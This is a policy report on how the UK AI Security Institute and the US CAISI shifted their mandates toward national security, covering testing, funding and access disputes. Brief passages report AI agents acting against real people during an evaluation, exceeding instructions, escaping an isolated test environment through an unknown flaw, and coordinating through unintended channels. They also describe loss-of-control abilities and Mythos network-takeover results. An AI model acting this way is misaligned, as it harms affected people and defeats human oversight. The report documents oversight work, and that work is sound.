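# Frontier AI as a national security matter: how states balance safety research against economic and security interests

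## What AI safety bodies do and why governments treat frontier AI as a security matter

Since November 2023, a growing number of governments have set up public institutes to test the most capable AI models and study the harm those models could do. Here, "AI safety body" means any such institute or office, whatever its current name. The same governments want these models for economic growth, their armed forces and their intelligence services, and some regard a rival's access to a leading model as a threat in itself. AI safety bodies depend on developers to provide unreleased models and on foreign counterparts to share findings, but other parts of government may have reasons to object to both.

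Britain and the United States set up the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November by making permanent a taskforce that had begun that spring with £100 million, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both started as advisory bodies that tested models and reported their findings to companies and ministers, without a regulator's legal power to demand documents and access and to act against companies that refuse. Ministers wrote in the UK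 government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the British institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers. They contrasted these institutes with the European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024 and regulates AI under the EU's AI Act.

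A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the standard rises quickly as models improve. In the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skill, two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The countries that signed the Bletchley summit's declaration also used a relative definition, covering models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. The American government has since added an absolute definition. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, a "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency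 (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify. People without a security clearance therefore can't judge whether a model meets the American definition, though they can form a fair idea of whether it meets the Bletchley one.

### From access to report

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. In Britain this requires the developer's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share anything. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies may agree because a government institute carries an implied threat of stricter rules for those that refuse. AISI's inability to punish companies for what it finds may also help it gain access. Developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator,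 according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

The testers then look for dangerous capabilities by measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether it can carry out long tasks without supervision. Some of this work requires secret information that companies do not have, which was one of the British government's original arguments for a public institute. Testers check the safeguards separately. A model may refuse to do something harmful that it is capable of doing, so they try to get past the refusal with the tricks a determined user would try. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's first public survey of its results, from December 2025, showed that safeguards had improved but still had weaknesses,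 and that protection varied a good deal between developers.

Tests reveal only the capabilities that testers manage to bring out. The British founding document says that evaluators may underestimate a model and rules out certifying any system as "safe". Testing also carries risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations in 2026 after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

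The last step is to report the results. The developer learns of weaknesses, ideally in time to fix them, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists national security partners and foreign counterparts among the recipients. The public learns much less. In February 2024, techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only selected results, with limits on proprietary and national-security information. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it tested more than 30 models in its first two years and shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. The restrictions on publication began before the institute added "security" to its name, so the name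 change cannot explain all of them.

### Three kinds of harm

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use a model to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons work. RUSI cites Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as saying that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The British plan of 2023 listed the abilities to watch for in these systems: deceiving human operators, copying themselves without help, and adapting to attempts to intervene.

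Social harms include biased decisions, discrimination, manipulation and damage to public trust. They mostly come from ordinary use of a product rather than from an attacker or a runaway system.

Britain's institute had all three in its remit from the start. Other lists group the risks differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the scientific evidence, puts loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

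The distinction matters because later mandates kept some of these harms and dropped others. Misuse involves an adversary, so it suits institutions already set up to deal with adversaries. Bias involves no adversary, and the responsible party is often a domestic company or a public office. Loss of control falls somewhere between, since it could cause damage on the scale that security officials worry about, but there is no enemy to deter. A mandate rewritten around national security would therefore probably keep misuse and drop bias, and it might keep or drop loss of control.

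The name of an AI safety or security body is a poor guide to its work. In the 2023 British document, "AI safety" means preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, while "AI security" means only protecting AI systems from attack. Yet the AI Security Institute lists research on whether models behave as intended, how to control them if they do not, and how they influence people, which goes well beyond guarding models against theft and sabotage.

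### What a state wants from frontier AI

A government weighs three interests when it decides what a safety body may do: reducing AI's risks, gaining economically from developing and adopting it, and gaining a military and intelligence advantage. The small taskforce that became Britain's institute briefly worked on more than one of these. Besides safety research, it had to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the country's AI capabilities. In November 2023 the safety research went to the institute and the other two jobs stayed with the ministry. The EU's AI Office and Singapore's institute never separated the work in this way, and CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* observes that each has to balance safety against innovation and adoption within one organisation.

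Safety and economic gain often go together. The British government expected that making AI safer would increase its adoption. Testing is also a business, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite an official estimate that Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The two interests conflict when a test delays a product or a finding embarrasses its maker. The goals of the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that these could require conflicting policy choices.

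The military interest is harder to observe. RUSI mentions claims that AI models supported the American operation to take Nicolás Maduro out of Venezuela. There is firmer evidence that people and tasks move between safety bodies and intelligence services. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, has served as AISI's interim director, and IFP lists work with the intelligence community on how foreign countries use AI among CAISI's duties. Safety bodies' budgets also vary widely. AISI reports £66 million a year, whereas IFP put CAISI's 2026 operating budget at about $15 million and estimated that it needed $84 million to carry out all its duties under the Action Plan.

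### One test result in three hands

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two tests of its hacking skills. The first used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The second test used a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second simulated network, but Shah (2026) reported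 in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

AISI concluded that the model, when told to and given network access, could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the April result shows a danger to small, weakly defended systems, but not whether well-defended ones are also at risk.

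A safety body treats this as a warning to share. AISI published it with advice to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs.

Developers treat the details behind a finding about a model's ability as a commercial secret, because they show how far ahead of its competitors the company is, which set-up brings out the ability and where the safeguards fail. IFP notes that companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret because of competition. Under the American order of June 2026, a developer that gives the government access gets confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms in return.

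An intelligence service can use a model that finds unknown flaws to get into other people's networks and to learn where its own are vulnerable. A flaw is useful only until it is repaired, and anyone else who has the model during that time can find the same flaw. This would explain why the order offers the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other partners. The order's concrete measures are defensive, among them a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, so the offensive use is an inference from what the models can do. The inference is supported by the NSA director's role in deciding which models are covered.

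### Securitisation

Securitisation, a term from security studies, is the political act of presenting an issue as a security threat, which justifies exceptional measures and secrecy. RUSI applies the term to frontier AI and argues that a small circle of officials increasingly decides who may use a model, when, and on what terms. Its main evidence is a comparison with the EU's AI Office, which can also demand access to models, but under published articles of a statute, whereas the American order relies on a threshold that no outsider can see.

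An issue can be securitised and still involve a real threat. The Mythos results show that much of the threat from frontier AI is real, and RUSI accepts that it warrants some security attention. The dispute is over how much secrecy the threat justifies and what that secrecy displaces. RUSI fears that a fixation on the most advanced models will distract from basic defences such as authentication and resistance to phishing. AISI's advice after testing Mythos consisted largely of such basics, which gives this concern some support.

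AI safety bodies have had a security element from the start. The British founding document included plans to draw on the defence and national security community. The bodies differ in how far security concerns shape their mandates and in who can still see their results.

### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation between countries can require four things: test methods, test results, access to models, and agreed restraint. They are listed from least to most sensitive, based on how much a government could lose if its partner proves unreliable. This ordering was created for this report to compare the cases, and no government or treaty uses it.

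AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. But AISI withholds the details of its own tests, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model to pass.

Test results are more sensitive because they describe weaknesses in a company's product and, sometimes, what an attacker could do with it. Britain promised in 2023 to share results with other countries where the models would be used if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", a condition that leaves much to the government's judgement.

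Access to models directly affects commercial and military interests, and access to American models depends on Washington's tolerance. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies", and reports the stated aim of securing American systems first. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned. The interruption was short, and on the official's account it concerned only who tests first, but it affected one of America's closest intelligence partners, which had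 no legal means of objecting.

Agreed restraint means that states, or the companies under them, commit not to build, release or use certain systems, or to slow down. It can reduce both growth and military advantage, and it makes sense to most governments only if rivals do the same and can prove it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count verification among the themes that remain underdeveloped. Safety bodies have little authority at this level. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to "mandate requirements for frontier developers", even for those it tests. Restraint belongs at the top of the order only where the commitment is binding, because a government can give up less by making a vague declaration in favour of caution than by sharing a single test result.

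## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. A Conservative government had founded the institute fifteen months earlier. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that its work "won't change". But Infosecurity Magazine, in *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, reported that the institute would now devote itself to countering cyber threats, and linked the change to Britain's refusal, days earlier, to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Enough documents are public to check both accounts.

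### The mandate before and after

Ministers set out the 2023 mandate in the founding paper they presented to Parliament. The sources for 2025 are a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and a letter in which Kyle (2025) explained the change to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. Both are dated 24 February.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
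| Purpose | Minimise surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI | Build evidence on the most serious risks, to help policymakers keep the country safe |
| Misuse | Cybercrime, chemical and biological science, disinformation, persuasion, acquiring weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Bias and discrimination | Among the social harms to test for | Out of scope; a job for other programmes in the ministry |
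| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Out of scope |
| Privacy, psychological harm, effects on democracy | Among the social harms to test for | Not listed |
| Loss of control | One of four testing priorities | Still in scope, as a risk of "tomorrow" |
| Models covered | Open and closed | Open and closed, from any country |
| Security partners | "The defence and national security community" | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, National Cyber Security Centre, Laboratory for AI Security Research, Home Office |
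| Who receives findings | Policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries, the public | Policymakers and allies |

Dropping bias narrowed the institute's remit. In 2023 the UK government had even suggested that the institute might build tools to look for bias in training data, but Kyle wrote to Onwurah that it would not focus on bias. The ministry would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. Kyle also ruled out freedom of speech, but this removed nothing, because the 2023 paper had never given the institute any work on it. He presumably wanted to show some audience what sort of body the institute was not. Privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy had all been on the 2023 list, and Kyle left them out without explanation.

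Most of the additions were partners. The new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and its subjects include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helps to assess scientific abilities that could be used for weapons as well as peaceful research. The founding paper had mentioned the defence and national security community in one sentence of its list of partners, whereas Kyle named each agency. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", though the 2023 scope already covered open models and set no national limit.

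Loss of control remained in the institute's remit, although the first announcement, a press release of 14 February, mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and crime but not AI systems escaping human control. Ten days later, in both texts, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". If the press mistook the renaming for a turn to cybersecurity, that was partly because the government's first announcement omitted this risk.

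Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is wrong about the mandate, since social harms were one of the institute's four testing priorities in 2023, but it may be closer to the truth about how the staff spent their time. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in February 2025 that the focus had been on security "from the start".

### What the institute worked on afterwards

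The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas. Two concern misuse, covering how much models help with cyberattacks and how well safeguards hold. Three concern loss of control, covering alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that do not) and autonomy (whether a model can do AI research by itself, copy itself or evade the people trying to stop it). The other two continue the 2023 concern with social harms, covering how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. The list includes neither bias nor biological weapons. Biological weapons are central to the mandate, so absence from a list of examples proves little by itself, but Kyle had ruled bias out in writing.

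The grants fit the same pattern. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first fund under its new name, which offered researchers up to £200,000 each to protect critical industries, prevent misuse and keep highly capable systems under human oversight. The Alignment Project, a consortium of funders that the institute works through, is much larger and distributes up to £27 million. That figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentary answer by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. An MP or peer had asked how the ministry defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan described the research but gave no exact definition and did not say whether departments share one.

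Its published findings also cover both kinds of risk. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend. On 29 November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who lead the institute, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about loss of control (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. According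 to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

That letter shows that the institute had not become a cybersecurity unit. Kyle's promise held for misuse and loss of control, and the work on loss of control has, if anything, grown. The promise did not hold for bias, unless the institute had never taken that part of its original mandate seriously. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that would also have fit its old name.

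In 2026 the government also began giving the institute jobs beyond testing and research. The institute is helping plan how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will also publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, to prepare for the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants.

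### Money, people and a new department

The founding paper promised to hold annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, mentions growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, listed the new money in the October 2026 Budget package as £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its £66 million annual budget, and £165 million for biosecurity. The package also put £60 million into the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the itemised total at £621 million, of which about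 two-thirds went to security.

The institute's leadership changed twice in a year. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted in August 2025 to run AI policy at its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). His new role, described in the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, covers both AI opportunities and the institute, so one official was now responsible for both promoting and testing AI. That autumn Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ official, became interim director. MLex, in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted the appointment as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety". Beaumont's record gave some grounds for this concern. His official biography, the UK government's *Interim Director*, lists speeding up the responsible adoption of AI among his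 duties at GCHQ, alongside understanding AI threats.

Events have not borne out MLex's reading. The alignment funding continued under Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ after less than a year, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Beaumont's successor, de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that de Zoete had been the government's part-time adviser on AI and investment since March. These appointments could suggest a drift towards business as easily as one towards the intelligence services. Another appointment matters for influence, because Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and kept both jobs (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*).

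Burnham, who took office in July 2026, broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister. Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved with it, and the department gained a new AI Taskforce to pursue growth. Testing AI and finding public-sector uses for it remain organisationally separate, as they have been since ministers divided them in 2023, but both are still in the same department. Narayan, who answers for the institute in Parliament, was minister for AI opportunities until July 2026.

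### Growth, and a partner among the tested

Kyle presented the renaming as economic policy as much as security policy. The written statement opens with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 programme to make Britain one of the world's biggest centres of AI innovation. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* listed "Growth Zones", public data for training models and wide use of AI in public services among the measures announced that month. Kyle argued that none of this was possible unless the government could mitigate the risks.

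Ministers have repeated the argument since. Narayan made it about the institute's first survey of results, in a comment published by Computer Weekly, and the Treasury joined the two aims again in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it leaves open what a government should do when a test turns out badly for a company its growth plans depend on.

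That question already applied on the day of the renaming. In the same press release, Kyle announced that the government and Anthropic, an American company whose models the institute tests, had agreed to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that its assistant Claude could help government agencies, and promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations. The government's new Sovereign AI unit arranged the agreement. "Sovereign AI" usually means capacity that a country controls and no foreign government can withdraw, which a partnership with an American developer cannot supply.

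Before the institute was renamed, a House of Lords committee asked for stronger governance and transparency at both the ministry and the institute to prevent regulatory capture, according to *Large language models and generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees.

The government can reply that a separate unit made the deal and that the institute kept its independence. In 2026 the institute published alarming results about Anthropic's models, which is some evidence of that independence. But outsiders see only selected results, so they could not easily tell if it had softened others. The financial ties have also grown. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. That is more than the £165 million of public money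 for biosecurity in the same package, and about three times the institute's annual spending.

### The argument over the security frame

Those who favour treating AI safety as a security matter can point first to the funding. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) reports that the government has put £115 million from its Defence Investment Plan into two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The incidents Narayan described to Parliament were mild cases of loss of control. Over the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had gone beyond their instructions. One used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and in another case hundreds of agents coordinated through unintended channels. The defence budget that pays for work on such incidents would probably not pay for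 research on biased hiring software.

Security clearances are another advantage, because a body inside the security community can get the secret information that weapons tests need. A further advantage is political attention. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter reached Burnham on a Sunday and became the centrepiece of a parliamentary hearing the next day.

Some supporters go further and argue that safety research had the wrong priorities from the start. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that the same Lords committee thought officials exaggerated the threat to human existence, and that it gave higher priority to cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation. Kyle's list of crimes a year later reads much like a response to the committee. The committee's case for taking near-term crime seriously still looks sound, but its dismissal of existential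 risk is harder to defend now that the government's own specialists are warning the Prime Minister about control.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made the best-known objection when Kyle announced the change. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf argued that this use is itself a security risk, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and extract sensitive data from models trained on it. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the institute might study these dangers, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve systems before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships.

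The government can answer that the defence laboratory helps to find out what models can do, which is different from approving them for military use, and that the institute does not certify anything as safe. Khlaaf gave no example of a model that the institute had approved without proper scrutiny, and could hardly have done so on the day of the announcement, so the charge about defence adoption remains a prediction. The point about industry partnerships is better supported now than it was then, given who is helping to equip the biosecurity laboratory.

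Critics also object that a security frame narrows the range of risks that anyone studies. They are wrong about loss of control, as the research record shows, but right that the institute neglects bias. The government's defence is that work on bias continues elsewhere, but this defence has weakened. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many of the regulators responsible for AI in their own fields lack money, powers and technical expertise, which leaves concerns about algorithmic bias partly unaddressed. Kyle had also told Onwurah that "my Department" was dealing with bias, but that department no longer exists. The government's summary of the break-up reassigns online safety and digital services but does not mention the fairness work.

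*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that affect ethnic minorities most, flag workers for discipline without good cause, and scan faces in public without consent. These cases fall outside a security mandate because none involves an adversary. The report also covers sexual deepfakes, on which the government has acted because a deepfake has a perpetrator. Some social harms can therefore be covered by a security mandate as crimes, but discrimination by a public office mostly can't.

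### Powers, a bill that has not come, and Parliament's access

The institute still cannot compel a company to do anything. This worried MPs in 2024, Computer Weekly reported, because developers had reportedly withheld some models from pre-release testing despite what they had agreed at Bletchley Park. Labour came to power promising to change this. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Kyle said the companies' voluntary commitments would become mandatory, and the government promised in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. A frontier AI bill was at one point being drafted but has not yet reached Parliament.

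Ministers have given several reasons for waiting. In a second answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said the government should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, which leaves the job to existing regulators. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the minister told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where AI is going. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually play a part, but that the institute already had early access to recent frontier models. Two months later the White House interrupted that access for 17 days.

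Supporters of an AI bill disagree about what it should do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, wants a regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they do harm, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). ControlAI wants to make the AI Security Institute itself the regulator, though this could damage the informal trust that now gives the institute access to companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report appeared on 14 September 2026, focused on different harms. It called for a dedicated bill to protect equality, privacy and people's right to a remedy, with a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for companies that damage human rights. Its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the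 committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was also struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The government's answers have been cautious. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The minister gave a fuller reply on 12 October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), telling MPs that Britain "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to assess their own risks and describing weeks of talks with those companies and the American government to keep the institute's access. The talks had succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.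 Narayan pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, as a possible route for new law on reporting near misses and on loss of control. The bill's duties fall mainly on essential services and their IT suppliers, so such amendments would probably leave developers free to withhold a model. The government also had two months to respond to the human rights committee, but the deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

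A British statute could give the institute a claim to access that doesn't depend on a minister's diplomacy, and it could penalise developers that refuse by fining them or keeping their products off the British market. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and British law could not oblige the US government to let American companies hand over an unreleased model.

Parliament has also had trouble getting access to the institute. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that MPs had asked in July for a meeting, waited almost two months for a reply, and then been offered a date in the conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", Byrne wrote. On the same day, Narayan told the Commons about the agent incidents. The institute had caused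 one of them in its own tests, in which it had deliberately enabled internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results, which is more than the law required. Scheduling disputes are common in Westminster, but MPs have an unusually good reason to want to question the staff of a body that runs dangerous experiments and publishes only part of what it learns.

The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee had by then taken the longer name of the ministry it oversees. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the institute's work as "invaluable" and listed ten gaps around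 it, including no legal power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Twelve days later, Burnham appeared before senior MPs with four principles for international agreement, including independent checks on developers. The domestic measures announced that day included a Cabinet committee on AI, a review of government cyber defences and the passage of the cyber bill, but no frontier AI bill.

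## How the United States rewrote the mandate of its AI safety institute

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, replaced the American institute's entire list of tasks. Britain's ministers made a smaller change, removing bias from their institute's remit but keeping most of the rest. Three of the six new American tasks concern foreign AI models or foreign regulations. But the staff continued to test American models before release, and they now have agreements with more companies than they had under President Biden.

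### Safety work with security partners

The institute began with a broad remit. In November 2023 the Department of Commerce (2023) asked it to help write standards for testing AI models and making them safe and secure, along with others for telling whether content came from an AI. It was also to give researchers places to test for emerging risks and known harms. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists work against algorithmic discrimination and on AI that protects privacy. The institute's May 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

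In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release and study with each company how to measure and reduce safety risks. The institute and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

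Three months later the institute formed and began chairing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members jointly design tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their subjects range from nuclear, chemical and biological dangers to "conventional military capabilities". The taskforce's stated aims included keeping America's lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology. So the Biden administration had already tied the institute to defence, intelligence and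 international rivalry two months before Trump took office.

### Lutnick's list

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Wikiwand encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan*. The institute had no statute of its own, so its survival depended on what the new administration wanted from it.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This describes the old institute poorly, as it had no power to regulate anyone, and Lutnick gave no example of censorship. Although he objected to the use of national security as a pretext,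 he made it the main reason for testing.

| Subject | Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main point of contact for testing and research |
| Risks to examine | Emerging risks and known impacts, including risks to individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
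| Discrimination and privacy | Reduce algorithmic discrimination; support privacy-preserving AI | Not listed |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Not named in the founding announcement | Not named |
| Rivals' models | Not listed | Assess their capabilities, adoption, security flaws, possible backdoors and foreign influence |
| Partners at home | Universities, industry, government, civil society | Industry, and the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
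| Work abroad | Align work with allies' institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure US dominance of AI standards |

Almost all of the work on misuse continued. CAISI still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and chairs TRAINS. Some less dramatic work continued too. NIST lists publications on the statistics of model evaluation and on monitoring models after release, and an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. Discrimination and privacy disappeared from the list, as did content authentication, which had little to do with the quarrel over safety.

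It is less clear whether the mandate covers loss of control. An official could read "demonstrable risks" as excluding dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, which in 2025 would have ruled out much of the research on AI systems escaping human control. But even if the list omits loss of control, CAISI has relevant expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, identifies Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety.

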